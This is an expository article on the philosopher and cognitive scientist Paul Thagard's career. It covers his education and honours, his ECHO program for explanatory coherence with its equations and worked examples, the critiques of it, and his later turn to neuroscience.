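# Paul Thagard: Career and Main Works

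## Education, posts and honours

Paul Thagard (born 28 September 1950 in Yorkton, Saskatchewan) is a Canadian philosopher and cognitive scientist, and Distinguished Professor Emeritus of Philosophy at the University of Waterloo in Ontario. Most of his work concerns how people decide what to believe, and his favourite example is how scientists choose between rival theories. He held a tenured post in philosophy at a branch of the University of Michigan and earned a master's degree in computer science while teaching there. He then left to build computer models of thinking at Princeton, funded by research grants. In 1992 he returned to a philosophy department, where he continued to write programs.

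Thagard started from inference to the best explanation, which means accepting a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. A doctor who finds a fever, a cough and a cloudy patch on a chest X-ray concludes that the patient has pneumonia because it explains all three, while the alternatives leave something out. The evidence does not prove the diagnosis, since another illness could produce the same signs, and the doctor has not simply counted past cases. The American philosopher Charles Peirce (1839–1914) called a closely related idea "abduction", and Gilbert Harman named the modern version in 1965.

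Thagard pursued the idea in cognitive science, the joint study of mind by psychology, artificial intelligence, philosophy, neuroscience, linguistics and anthropology. He wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Cognitive Science* (1996) and last revised it in 2023. In it, he dates the field's intellectual start to the mid-1950s, when researchers began to explain thinking by mental representations and procedures that operate on them. The Cognitive Science Society and its journal followed two decades later. Psychologists contribute experiments on people, and AI researchers contribute working programs. Thagard describes the philosopher's part as asking what a representation or an explanation is, and how people ought to think as well as how they do.

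### Saskatoon, Cambridge and Toronto

At 15, Thagard had a Saturday job shelving books at the Saskatoon Public Library. In *My Journey to Neurophilosophy*, Thagard (2023) recalls coming across Bertrand Russell's *Why I Am Not a Christian* there while he was attending a Catholic high school and already doubted what it taught. Around the same time, he shelved a careers book about professors and decided to become a professor of philosophy. He took a BA at the University of Saskatchewan in 1971, scoring 100% in formal logic. One of his teachers there told him about an obscure scholarship that sent a Canadian undergraduate to Cambridge for a second BA.

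At Cambridge, Thagard had to choose between two courses of study. He chose logic and philosophy of science for the logic, but the philosophy of science turned out to matter more. Ian Hacking, a young Canadian philosopher at Thagard's college, Peterhouse, was lecturing on the history of ideas of probability and set him weekly essays. Thagard also heard Gerd Buchdahl lecture on the ties between the history of philosophy and the history of science. The mainstream lectures impressed him less. One lecturer spent much of a term on the meaning of the sentence "A vixen is a female fox." For one essay, Hacking assigned Noam Chomsky's *Language and Mind*, which describes a child's learning of language as a kind of abduction. This led Thagard to Peirce's work, and from there to Harman's.

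He graduated with first-class honours in 1973. The University of Waterloo's staff profile, *Paul Thagard*, dates his Cambridge MA to 1973, but his curriculum vitae of August 2025 (Thagard, 2025) dates the BA to 1973 and the MA to 1977. The curriculum vitae is the better guide, since Cambridge lets its graduates convert a BA into an MA some years later without further study.

Thagard then took an MA (1974) and a PhD (1977) at Toronto. His thesis, "Explanation and Scientific Inference", dealt with Peirce, Harman and, above all, examples from the history of science. "The Best Explanation: Criteria for Theory Choice", which the *Journal of Philosophy* published in 1978, grew out of the thesis. Thagard continued to test theories of reasoning on real episodes of science, which he still considers far better examples of knowledge than the invented cases analytic philosophers tend to argue over.

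His supervisor, Bas van Fraassen, became one of the best-known critics of the inference that Thagard was studying. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), van Fraassen argued that a scientist who accepts a theory need only believe that it gets the observable facts right. In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), he added that the best explanation may be the best of a bad lot, because people can compare only the hypotheses that somebody has thought of, and the true one may not be among them. Thagard continued to disagree. In an interview with Marshall, in *Brains to Social Sciences*, he said that science aims to describe and explain the world and often succeeds, citing as evidence the technology that works because of it and the wide agreement in advanced fields. That is a fair reply for theories with a long record, but it is weaker for a hypothesis that has only just beaten two competitors, where van Fraassen's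 objection is strongest.

### Michigan and "Induction"

In 1977, when philosophy jobs were scarce, Thagard found a tenure-track post at the University of Michigan-Dearborn, a small campus in suburban Detroit. He lived in Ann Arbor, where the main university is. In the winter of 1978, looking for intellectual company, he sat in on two coordinated courses. The philosopher Alvin Goldman taught a seminar connecting psychology with epistemology, the theory of knowledge. The social psychologist Richard Nisbett taught from the manuscript of *Human Inference*, the book he was writing with Lee Ross about the strategies and failings of everyday judgement.

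Nisbett's course introduced Thagard to cognitive psychology, and in particular to the schema, a mental bundle of the features typical of a kind of thing. People apply a schema by approximate match rather than by strict definition. Thomas Kuhn had described the history of science as a succession of "paradigms", and Thagard thought schemas could describe the structure of scientific knowledge far more precisely. In February he read Marvin Minsky's paper on frames, which are schemas in a form that a computer can store and use. Until then he had not been interested in computers. By 1979 he had a small faculty grant for a project called "Theories and Frames".

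Thagard and Richard Nisbett wrote several papers together, and in 1980 Nisbett organised a discussion group on induction with Thagard, the computer scientist John Holland and the cognitive psychologist Keith Holyoak. The four met in Thagard's apartment because the others had families. They needed two meetings to find out that each meant something different by "schema". Grants from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and the Systems Development Foundation supported the project between 1982 and 1984, and MIT Press published the resulting book, *Induction: Processes of Inference, Learning, and Discovery*, in 1986.

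Holland, Holyoak, Nisbett and Thagard used "induction" for every kind of inference that extends knowledge under uncertainty, including analogy and abduction as well as generalising from examples. They argued that the form of statements alone cannot determine how strongly evidence supports a generalisation, although many philosophers had looked for a formal logic of induction that would do this. Their argument rested partly on experiments in which Nisbett and colleagues asked people to imagine exploring an unfamiliar island. People told that one sample of a new metal conducted electricity were ready to conclude that nearly all of the metal did, but people told about one obese member of an unknown tribe drew no such conclusion about the tribe. The two inferences have the same form, but people treat them differently because they already know that samples of a metal hardly vary in conductivity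 and that human beings vary a great deal in weight.

Form also doesn't determine which generalisations are worth making, since anyone looking around a room could produce endless true but useless ones. According to *Induction*, what a person, an animal or a program learns depends on what it is trying to do and on where its expectations have just failed.

The system uses rules with a condition and an action, such as "if it is a dog, expect it to bark". Several rules apply to any situation and compete. A rule tends to win if it has a good record and fits the case closely, and the outcome then strengthens or weakens it. A failed prediction prompts a new rule. Someone who meets a silent breed of dog can keep the old rule and add a narrower one that overrides it for that breed. Layers of defaults and exceptions build up into a mental model, a simplified copy of some part of the world that is wrong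 in places but improves with use. Much of this came from Holland's classifier systems, programs in which rules compete and new rules are made from parts of successful ones. The approach attracted Thagard because it let one try to write a program for discovery, which many philosophers of science had left to luck or genius.

Thagard wanted to write the programs himself, so he took graduate courses in computer science and earned an MS from the University of Michigan in 1985. That same year, he and Holyoak presented a conference paper on a simulated discovery of the wave theory of sound. Writing a program requires stating a hypothesis exactly, and running the program shows whether the hypothesis produces the behaviour in question. Thagard argued for this method in *Computational Philosophy of Science* (1988). He also tried a neuroscience course at Michigan but found it boring because it did not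 connect with the kind of thinking scientists do. He did not completely change his mind about neuroscience until the 2000s.

### Princeton and Waterloo

In 1985 Thagard married the psychologist Ziva Kunda, a former graduate student of Nisbett's, who became an assistant professor at Princeton. He followed her there, spending his first year as a visitor while still an associate professor at Dearborn, a post he held from 1981 to 1986. He was then a research psychologist in Princeton's psychology department from 1986 to 1989 and a senior research cognitive scientist until 1992. Both posts were untenured and externally funded. The U.S. Army Research Institute for the Behavioral and Social Sciences funded two successive projects with Holyoak, on analogy and on how people solve ill-structured problems. Thagard calls the move "scary" but denies that he was leaving philosophy, since he thought computational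 models were a better way of doing the philosophy of science he cared about. His work at Princeton supports this, since it was there in 1987 that he wrote ECHO, the program for weighing rival explanations on which much of his reputation rests.

In 1992 he and Kunda both took tenured positions at the University of Waterloo. He was appointed mainly in philosophy, with cross-appointments in psychology and computer science, and drew students from all three. A university grant for developing cognitive science research ran from 1993 to 1995. Thagard founded the university's Cognitive Science Program and directed it from 1995 to 2014. His early research assistants included Chris Eliasmith, an engineering student whom Waterloo hired back in 2004 and whose theory of the brain later changed Thagard's own. The book *Bots and Beasts* grew out of a course Thagard designed for the program on intelligence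 in machines, humans and other animals.

Thagard retired from teaching in 2016, having, in his words, "exhausted my tolerance for bureaucratic bungling", and became Distinguished Professor Emeritus in 2017. His fellowship at the Balsillie School of International Affairs, from 2015 to 2022, reflects his work with political scientists on ideology and conflict. After retiring, he wrote full time. Oxford University Press published his three-volume *Treatise on Mind and Society* in 2019, and he had published four more books by July 2025. In October 2025, his *Bio/Contact* listed another book as in press and one on the weight-loss drug Ozempic as in progress. UQAM's *Paul Thagard* lists him on the programme of a session about coherence and abduction in Montreal on 2 June 2026.

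### The textbook and the encyclopedia entry

Many students probably first encountered Thagard through *Mind: Introduction to Cognitive Science*, which MIT Press published in 1996 and reissued in a revised edition in 2005. Together, the two editions have appeared in at least eight other languages. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Paul R. Thagard*, the book's central claim is that the mind has representations comparable to a computer's data structures and procedures comparable to its algorithms. Researchers disagree about what those representations are, and the encyclopedia entry, whose first version also dates from 1996, largely describes that disagreement.

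Thagard describes every approach there in the same form. He names something to explain, such as why people behave intelligently in some task, and then gives the pattern of explanation that the approach offers. For rules, the pattern is that people have mental rules and procedures for searching among possible solutions and forming new rules, and that these procedures produce the behaviour. He does the same for logic, concepts, analogies and images, and for several theories that start from networks of neurons. This makes it easy to see where two theories compete and where they describe different levels of the same thing.

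The entry is less neutral than it looks. Thagard writes that the psychological plausibility of Bayesian models, which treat thinking as calculation with probabilities, is debatable. Many psychologists would agree, but Thagard also has a side in the dispute. He told Marshall that Bayesian theories apply at best to the mind of God, and recommended his own theory instead. He does admit in the entry that the simple networks he favours are very rough approximations to real neurons.

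The philosopher Jay Garfield was hard on Thagard's textbook *Mind* in *Just what is cognitive science anyway*, which also reviewed a more advanced book by Barbara Von Eckardt. He found Thagard's treatment accessible to any first-year student but "extremely thin" on each issue. His more important complaint was that neither book took linguistics or neuroscience seriously as part of the field. He had a point about neuroscience, and it matches what Thagard has since written about his own interests in those years. The second edition of *Mind* has a chapter on the brain.

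In the spring 2000 version of his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Cognitive Science*, Thagard counted more than sixty universities in North America and Europe with cognitive science programmes. By the 2023 revision, the number was over one hundred and included universities in Asia and Australia.

### Honours

Thagard has received two Killam awards. The earlier one, the Killam Research Fellowship, funds research time for a particular project. In *Ten Canadian scientists and scholars win Killam Research Fellowships* (2007), the Canada Council for the Arts, which then administered both awards, explained that fellows received $70,000 a year for two years of full-time research. Thagard held the fellowship from 1997 to 1999 for "Making Sense: Coherence in Thought and Action", and published the book *Coherence in Thought and Action* in 2000.

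Thagard won the Killam Prize, which rewards a whole career, in 2013. There are five a year, one for each broad area of research, and each was then worth $100,000. The Canada Council announced his prize in *Canada Council Arts announces 500 000 Killam Prizes* (2013), and the Governor General of Canada (2013) listed him as the laureate for the humanities ahead of a ceremony at Rideau Hall on 23 April. Andrew Brook, the Carleton University philosopher who nominated him, called him "Canada's most respected and influential cognitive scientist". Brook's more specific reason was that Thagard had shown that many developments in scientific theory can be understood computationally. Thagard set the money aside for research, according to the University of Waterloo's *2013 Killam Prize winner explores the mind through philosophy, science*.

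Thagard's 2007 Molson Prize was also for lifetime achievement, and for continuing contributions to Canada's cultural and intellectual life. The Canada Council gives two Molson Prizes a year, one in the arts and one in the social sciences and humanities, and a peer jury picks both winners. Each was then worth $50,000. Thagard founded the cognitive science programme at Waterloo, but the council's announcement, quoted in *Paul Thagard wins Molson Prize* (Day-Hamilton, 2007), goes too far in crediting him with co-founding cognitive science itself. In his own history of the field, Thagard names the founders as George Miller, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Noam Chomsky, and dates their breakthrough to around 1956, when he was a small child.

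Three learned societies have made Thagard a fellow. The Royal Society of Canada elected him in 1999; it had 2,372 fellows in 2019, according to its *Annual Report 2019* (2019). The Cognitive Science Society, whose fellows also include Holyoak, Nisbett and Eliasmith, made him a fellow in 2006. It requires research of sustained excellence and sustained impact on the field, according to its *Society Fellows*. Thagard had served on its governing board from 1996 to 2002 and chaired it in 1998–99. The Association for Psychological Science, which reserves the title for sustained and outstanding contributions to psychology, made him a fellow in 2009, an unusual distinction for someone whose doctorate is in philosophy. Waterloo gave him its Award for Excellence in Research in 2003 and a University Research Chair from 2005 to 2012.

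## Explanatory coherence and the ECHO program

In his 1978 paper "The Best Explanation", Thagard argued that a theory explains better if it covers more kinds of fact, if it needs fewer special assumptions, and if it resembles explanations that already work elsewhere. The first two criteria often conflict. Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning bodies and heated metals give off a substance called phlogiston, but they could not easily explain why metals gain weight when heated in air. A defender could add the assumption that phlogiston has negative weight. The theory then explained one more fact but needed one more special assumption, and Thagard had no procedure for deciding whether the change made it a better explanation.

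PI, the program at the centre of *Computational Philosophy of Science* (1988), formed new hypotheses and compared them. But the method Thagard became known for came out of his work on analogy with Keith Holyoak. Their first computer model of analogy was, as Thagard recalls, "not very impressive, even to us". In 1987 the journal *Science* asked Holyoak to review two volumes on connectionist networks, in which many simple units excite and inhibit one another until the network settles into a stable pattern. Holyoak saw that such a network might be used to find which parts of two analogous things correspond.

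Thagard wrote a program that works out which parts of an analogy correspond. In the comparison of Socrates to a midwife of ideas, for example, Socrates might correspond to the midwife, the mother or the baby. The program has one unit for each possible pairing. Units for pairings that fit together excite each other, and units for pairings that would give Socrates two counterparts inhibit each other. Within a couple of weeks, the program could handle complicated examples. The work led to a book with Holyoak, *Mental Leaps* (1995), and to a related program that searches memory for analogies. Given a description of *West Side Story* and a store of 25 Shakespeare plays, that program picked out *Romeo and Juliet*.

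One evening Thagard wondered what other problems the same method could solve, and thought of the choice between theories. He could treat breadth and simplicity as constraints of different strengths and use a network to search for the set of beliefs that best satisfied them overall, an approach computer scientists call constraint satisfaction.

### The principles

Thagard presented the theory in *Explanatory coherence* (1989), published in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, a journal that prints critical commentaries alongside its main articles. The theory's seven principles are built on a relation between two propositions, which cohere if they hold together and "incohere" if they resist holding together. The first principle makes both relations symmetric, so if a hypothesis coheres with a piece of evidence, the evidence coheres equally with the hypothesis.

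The theory relies most on its second principle, which states that a hypothesis coheres with what it explains and that hypotheses that jointly explain something cohere with each other. The more hypotheses an explanation needs, the weaker each of these ties becomes, so the theory favors simpler explanations. Explanation here requires more than logical implication. General relativity together with today's baseball scores implies everything that general relativity implies alone, but Thagard (1997) remarks in *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence* that a scientist who offered the pair as an explanation of planetary motion would be ridiculed.

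The third principle is that analogous hypotheses cohere when they explain analogous facts. Darwin, for example, supported natural selection partly by comparing it with selection by breeders. The fourth gives reports of observation some acceptability of their own, but a report can still be rejected if it fits badly with everything else. The fifth is that contradictory propositions incohere. The last two make the acceptability of a proposition and the coherence of a whole system depend on all these pairwise relations together.

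Thagard later added a principle of competition, under which two hypotheses that explain the same fact incohere unless an explanatory connection joins them. For example, a meteorite and a fall in sea level could both have helped to kill the dinosaurs, so the two hypotheses do not contradict each other, but scientists treat them as rivals.

### How ECHO works

ECHO turns these principles into a network. The user enters the propositions, marks some of them as evidence, and states which hypotheses explain what and which propositions contradict each other. The program makes a unit for each proposition. It puts an excitatory link (with a positive weight) between propositions that cohere and an inhibitory link (with a negative weight) between those that incohere. If an explanation needs two hypotheses, each link gets half the usual weight. A special unit with its activation fixed at 1 has an excitatory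 link to every piece of evidence.

The other units normally start at 0. On each cycle ECHO recalculates all of them at once:

netⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼ aᵢ(t)

aⱼ(t+1) = aⱼ(t)(1 − d) + netⱼ(max − aⱼ(t)), if netⱼ is above 0

aⱼ(t+1) = aⱼ(t)(1 − d) + netⱼ(aⱼ(t) − min), otherwise

Here aⱼ(t) is the activation of unit j at cycle t, and wᵢⱼ is the weight of the link between units i and j. The net input, netⱼ, is the sum of the activations of all units linked to j, each multiplied by the weight of its link. The decay d removes a small part of a unit's activation on every cycle, so a unit with no net input drifts back to 0. The limits max and min are 1 and −1, and input pushing a unit toward a limit has less effect the closer the unit is to it. The cycles continue until the activations stop changing. ECHO then accepts the propositions with activations above 0 and rejects those with activations below 0.

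Suppose that hypothesis H1 explains the evidence E1 and E2, that H2 explains only E1, and that H1 and H2 contradict each other. Thagard's default settings are 0.04 for excitation, −0.06 for inhibition and 0.05 for decay, and the links from the special unit can also have the excitatory weight of 0.04. On the first cycle only the special unit is active, so E1 and E2 each rise to 0.04 × 1 = 0.04 and the hypotheses stay at 0. On the second cycle, H1 receives 0.04 × 0.04 from each piece of evidence, or 0.0032 in all, while H2 receives 0.0016. From the third cycle on, the two hypotheses also inhibit each other.

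| Cycle | E1 | E2 | H1 | H2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.076 | 0.076 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.009 | 0.004 |
| 20 | 0.418 | 0.408 | 0.224 | 0.057 |
| Settled | 0.518 | 0.548 | 0.513 | −0.167 |

H2's activation rises at first because H2 explains E1. It peaks at about cycle 21, when decay and inhibition from H1 together begin to outweigh support from E1, and it falls below zero at about cycle 45. E1 ends with slightly lower activation than E2, even though two hypotheses explain it, because its link to the rejected H2 reduces its activation.

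### Oxygen against phlogiston

Thagard's best-known historical test of ECHO used Antoine Lavoisier's case for the oxygen theory. Thagard entered eight pieces of evidence into the program, including that burning gives off heat and light, that it happens only in the presence of pure air, and that a burned body gains exactly the weight of the air it absorbs. He represented the oxygen theory with six hypotheses, such as that oxygen has weight and that a burning body combines with it, and the phlogiston theory with another six.

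In Thagard's encoding, oxygen hypotheses explained seven of the eight facts and phlogiston hypotheses explained three. Only the phlogiston hypotheses explained why a burning body can set another alight. Thagard also entered as a direct contradiction the claims that oxygen joins a burning body and that phlogiston leaves it, and did the same with the matching claims about a metal heated in air. The network settled with the oxygen theory accepted and the phlogiston theory rejected.

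ECHO's preference for Lavoisier's theory is hardly surprising given a score of seven to three, and Thagard made most of the important decisions before the program ran. He chose the facts, worded the propositions and judged what explained what, following Lavoisier's own polemic against phlogiston. A defender of phlogiston would have drawn up a different list. Assuming that phlogiston has negative weight, for instance, would have linked it to more of the evidence but required an extra hypothesis. The test does show that a single procedure, applied to Lavoisier's argument as he saw it, reaches his conclusion without a separate rule for weighing breadth against simplicity.

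Coherence may not explain why chemists changed their minds. Thagard wrote that the vast majority had adopted the oxygen theory by 1789. Hasok Chang, in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, argues that no theory of scientific method has explained the Chemical Revolution as philosophers usually describe it, and he takes that failure as a reason to re-examine the history.

Thagard extended the approach in *Conceptual Revolutions* (1992), which the Association of American Publishers named the outstanding psychology book of its year. He also examined how scientists reorganise their concepts. Copernicus, for example, reclassified the Earth as a planet rather than just adding a belief about it. *How Scientists Explain Disease* (1999) covers a recent case, the theory that bacteria cause most stomach ulcers. Gastroenterologists found the theory implausible in the early 1980s but had largely accepted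 it by the mid-1990s, after trials showed that antibiotics cured patients. Thagard treats both responses as reasonable judgements of coherence given the evidence at the time, and attributes much of the change to experiments and social processes.

### A general definition, and why it is hard to compute

ECHO existed before anyone had defined exactly what it was meant to maximise. Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997) gave the definition in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, which the journal *Cognitive Science* published in 1998. A coherence problem has a finite set of elements, which may be propositions, actions, goals or the possible meanings of words. Some pairs of elements have a positive constraint between them and some a negative one, each with a weight. A solution divides the elements into an accepted set A and a rejected set R. A positive constraint is satisfied if both its elements are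 in the same set, and a negative one if they are in different sets. The coherence W of a division is the total weight of the constraints it satisfies, and the problem is to find the division with the greatest W.

In the small example, accepting E1, E2 and H1 while rejecting H2 satisfies every constraint except the link between H2 and E1. If the special evidence unit counts as an element that is always accepted, W is 0.22 out of a possible 0.26. Accepting all four propositions gives 0.20, and accepting H2 in place of H1 gives 0.18.

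Four elements can be divided in only 16 ways, so checking them all is easy. A hundred elements can be divided in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, about 1.27 × 10³⁰. Thagard and Verbeurgt proved that the problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for a large family of problems that computer scientists believe have none. Their proof uses one of those problems, MAX CUT, in which points joined by lines must be divided into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between the groups. Replacing every line with a negative constraint turns MAX CUT into a coherence problem. The philosopher Elijah Millgram had conjectured in 1991 that computing coherence was intractable.

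Thagard and Verbeurgt therefore compared approximate methods. Considering the elements one at a time is quick but unreliable. On a network shaped like the example above, it can accept the weaker hypothesis merely because it was considered first. Semidefinite programming guarantees at least 0.878 of the best possible W. ECHO's kind of network has no such guarantee and may in principle never settle, but every ECHO network they had tried settled in fewer than 200 cycles, including some with more than 150 propositions. ECHO's results matched those of semidefinite programming except in the handling of ties.

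The definition let Thagard treat very different kinds of thinking as one kind of problem. In a decision, for example, the elements are actions and goals, with a positive constraint where an action helps to achieve a goal and a negative one where two actions exclude each other. *Coherence in Thought and Action* (2000) applies the idea to knowledge, ethics, politics and emotion. According to Metapsychology's review of the book, the second chapter contains all of the technical core and is the one critics need to attack.

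In *The Incoherence of Heuristically Explaining Coherence*, Wright argued that the claim that people make reasonable inferences by maximizing coherence is conceptually confused. If finding the maximum is intractable, people presumably don't find it. If they use a shortcut instead, the shortcut computes something else, and the theory needs an account of what that is. Thagard and Verbeurgt can point out that different methods gave closely matching results on the cases they tried, but researchers had encoded all of those cases.

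### Does the encoding fix the result?

One part of the objection that the modeller decides the outcome in advance concerns the numerical settings. Mills and Gutierrez (2016), in *Paul Thagard Explanatory Coherence*, list five adjustable parameters in the 1989 version, including the weight given to simplicity and the degree of "skepticism", and say their variability seems arbitrary. Thagard replied that a single set of defaults covering many cases is much less arbitrary than settings tuned to each. He later tested most of the major examples with 1,000 runs each, varying excitation, inhibition and decay between 0.01 and 0.1. The networks performed well as long as excitation stayed low relative to inhibition, which is a good answer to this part of the objection.

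The encoding is harder to defend. If the programmer adds one line to the small example to indicate that H2 also explains E2, both hypotheses end at about 0.34, and ECHO accepts both even though they contradict each other. Thagard acknowledged in 1989 that the programmer's choices could affect the output. He also had no definition of explanation to settle disputes about what to encode.

Commentators raised other questions in responses printed with the 1989 article. Thagard denied that ECHO was a return to positivism, the view that science rests on observation and logic, because ECHO relies heavily on theories and can reject data. Mangan and Palmer (1989), in *New science for old*, found the article paradoxical but granted that its view of science was progressive and compatible with Kuhn and holistic explanation. Another commentator, Eric Dietrich, asked whether the theory belonged to philosophy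 of science or to psychology. Thagard wanted it to belong to both, as an account of how people think and how they ought to think.

The psychological half can be tested. Ranney and Thagard (1988), in *Explanatory Coherence and Belief Revision in Naïve Physics*, modelled people learning elementary physics by predicting how objects would move. One of them, "Pat", first predicted that an object dropped by a walking man falls straight down. Several tasks later, while thinking about a ball thrown upwards at an angle, she noticed that it moves horizontally at the top of its path, as the dropped object does when released. If the dropped object fell straight down, the ball should do the same from there, but she knew that it didn't, so she gave up her first prediction.

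Ranney and Thagard took Pat's propositions, explanations and contradictions from what she had said aloud. They ran ECHO with her early beliefs and added the later ones after 15 cycles. The activation of the straight-down belief rose sharply and then fell until ECHO rejected it, much as Pat had. The simulation reproduces both the order of her changes of mind and the result, but it covers only one person's reasoning, and the researchers already knew the outcome when they encoded it.

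Later work dealt with part of that weakness. *Protocol Modeling, Bifurcation/Bootstrapping, and Convince Me* describes using ECHO to predict in advance how believable people would find statements in a text, and checking how well different coders agreed. It also describes Convince Me, software that lets people enter their own arguments and ratings so that researchers can compare the ratings with ECHO's. Schank and Ranney tested whether ECHO's evaluations predict people's evaluations. Thagard and Verbeurgt report that several such studies found strong correlations between people's confidence and ECHO's activations.

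ECHO does not fit human data perfectly. Ranney's group also built a variant, WanderECHO, which updates beliefs in a partly random order instead of all at once, and it matched the data better than the original. This suggests that people look for coherence among the beliefs they are attending to at the time. Thagard's own claim is now fairly modest. He told Marshall that explanatory coherence at least approximates how people think when they are free of the usual distortions.

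The legal cases show how hard it is for ECHO to describe both how people reason and how they should reason. In 1989 Thagard applied ECHO to the murder trial of Craig Peyer, a California highway patrolman. The program rejected the hypothesis that Peyer was innocent, although the first jury had failed to agree. Mills and Gutierrez see this as a gap between ECHO and human reasoning. A second jury convicted Peyer in 1988, so one could equally say that ECHO reasoned better than the first jury. But if a mismatch can always count as the jurors' mistake, trials cannot test whether ECHO describes how jurors think.

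### Coherence and truth

Philosophers have long complained that coherence theories are circular, because each belief is justified by others that it helps to justify. Thagard and Verbeurgt answer that circularity is a fault in step-by-step reasoning, but a network evaluates all its elements together. This explains how a network can compute mutual support without a regress. It leaves open whether the resulting beliefs are true, since fictional stories can also be coherent.

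Under their definition, swapping the accepted and rejected sets leaves W unchanged unless evidence gets special treatment, because the swap doesn't change which elements are grouped together. Without that treatment, believing only H2 in the small example would be exactly as coherent as believing E1, E2 and H1. Thagard answers that observation and experiment get priority, though not guaranteed acceptance, and that they involve causal contact with the world. He rejects the view that truth is simply coherence. He holds that the existence of an external world is the best explanation of why scientists can repeat one another's experiments and why people can't have whatever experiences they want.

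Millgram, who had worked with Thagard on coherence in decision-making, argued further that even if the most coherent set of beliefs is true, nobody can be sure of finding it. People must settle for an approximation, and a set of beliefs that is nearly as coherent may have very different contents. In the small example, accepting every proposition means accepting a contradiction, yet it scores 0.20, which is about 91% of the best score of 0.22 and above the 0.878 guarantee.

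Thagard replied in 2007 that we should look at how a theory develops, not at the coherence of one set of beliefs at one time. He argued that a theory is probably at least approximately true if it keeps explaining more phenomena and scientists keep deepening it by finding the underlying mechanisms. This is a better argument, but it rests more on the record of successful science than on anything ECHO calculates. ECHO also compares only the hypotheses its user enters, so van Fraassen's worry that the winning hypothesis may be the best of a bad lot still applies. One of Thagard's revised principles partly addresses this by making a hypothesis less acceptable if it leaves much of the relevant evidence unexplained. A theory that explained the stock market crashes of 1929 and 1987 but no others would become less acceptable, even without a rival.

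### The dispute with Bayesians

Bayesians hold that probability theory already provides a way to evaluate hypotheses. They start with a probability for the hypothesis, estimate how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true and if it were false, and calculate a new probability. The rules follow from axioms, and the probabilities have a settled meaning.

Thagard set out to make the comparison exact by translating ECHO's input into the probabilistic networks that the computer scientist Judea Pearl had developed. The translation is possible, and he concedes that at one level it makes ECHO a special case of a probabilistic network. But he objects that a probabilistic network requires the probability of each fact under every combination of its possible causes. In the Lavoisier case, three oxygen hypotheses and three phlogiston hypotheses bear on why burning gives off heat and light.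 That makes 64 combinations for that one fact, and nobody knows what probability an eighteenth-century chemist would have given for any of them. Pearl's calculations are also complicated by loops, which appear in ECHO's networks whenever two hypotheses explain the same two facts but do ECHO no harm.

The philosopher Clark Glymour suggested in 1992 that a few simple equations could replace ECHO. Thagard tried them and found that they accepted some propositions of Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy over those of Copernicus.

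The objection that Bayesian methods need too many numbers is weaker than it looks. ECHO doesn't need 64 numbers because it gives every explanation the same basic strength, but a Bayesian could also simplify by assuming that each cause acts independently. Thagard himself describes ECHO as an efficient approximation to probabilistic reasoning, which leaves probability as the standard. Bayesians can also check their probabilities against outcomes. If a forecaster gives many hypotheses a probability of 70%, about seven in ten of them should turn out to be true. ECHO lacks this check because an activation of 0.51 doesn't correspond to any expected frequency.

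## From neural networks to a theory of mind based on the brain

Thagard had long known that ECHO's units were only loosely like neurons. Each unit stands for a whole proposition, but in a brain thousands of neurons together represent a single idea. He kept the units because they let him model choices between scientific theories.

In *Neurophilosophy* (1986), the philosopher Patricia Churchland argued that brain science was central to old questions about knowledge and reality. Thagard read the book avidly when it came out but was not convinced, because psychology and artificial intelligence already gave him what he wanted. By his own account, the study of emotion and the work of a former student changed his mind.

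In 1993 a graduate student, Allison Barnes, proposed that empathy is a kind of analogy, in which you understand another person's situation by matching it to one of your own and carrying over how you felt. This made Thagard see emotion as part of analogy and of thinking generally, and he turned to *Descartes' Error* (1994) by the neurologist Antonio Damasio. Damasio described patients with damage to the front of the brain who could still reason well in tests but made disastrous decisions. He argued that they had lost the bodily signals that mark some options as good and others as bad. In 2004 Thagard and an engineering student, Brandon Wagar, published a model of these effects whose artificial neurons fire in pulses, as real ones do.

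*Hot Thought* (2006) collects Thagard's work on emotion from these years. It includes a successor to ECHO in which each unit has an emotional value as well as a degree of acceptance. Thagard used this program to model the jury that acquitted O. J. Simpson of murder in 1995, and judged that feelings about Simpson and the police explained the verdict better than explanatory coherence alone. The program can model jurors whose verdict differs from ECHO's output, but the programmer has to choose the emotional values as well as the links.

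After the death of his wife, Ziva Kunda, in 2004, Thagard turned to neuroscience to explain how life can have meaning. In *The Brain and the Meaning of Life* (2010), he argued that love, work and play give it meaning because they satisfy basic human needs. He returned to his older subject in *The Cognitive Science of Science* (2012). A review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* says the book widens the field by adding emotion to "cold" cognition, and neural and social explanations to psychological ones. The review also notes that Thagard mostly discusses how people select among explanations and says less about what makes something an explanation at all, a gap that ECHO's critics had also found.

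### How a semantic pointer works

In the 1990s, Thagard's research assistant Chris Eliasmith kept insisting on more realistic neural networks. He had found a method by Tony Plate that solved a problem connectionist networks handled badly. "Dog bites person" and "person bites dog" contain the same three ideas, so a network that merely activates all three represents both sentences the same way. ECHO could give each sentence its own unit, but the units would have no parts, so nothing in the program would show that both sentences are about dogs.

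Plate represented each word by a vector, which is a list of numbers, and each role in a sentence by another vector. An operation called circular convolution binds a word to its role. It takes two vectors a and b of length n and produces a third of the same length:

(a ⊛ b)ₖ = Σᵢ aᵢ b₍ₖ₋ᵢ₎

The positions run in a circle, so the last is next to the first. Adding the bound pairs gives a vector for the sentence:

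S = agent ⊛ dog + verb ⊛ bites + patient ⊛ person

A small example shows why binding preserves the order. Let "dog" be (1, 1, −1, −1) and "person" be (1, −1, 1, −1). The example omits the verb, which is the same in both sentences. Let the agent role be (0, 1, 0, 0) and the patient role be (0, 0, 1, 0). With these roles, binding a word to "agent" moves its numbers one place to the right, and binding it to "patient" moves them two places. Numbers moved past the end return to the front.

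In "dog bites person", "dog" becomes (−1, 1, 1, −1), "person" stays (1, −1, 1, −1), and the sum is (0, 0, 2, −2). In "person bites dog", the sum is (−2, 0, 0, 2). Without the roles, both sentences would give (2, 0, 0, −2).

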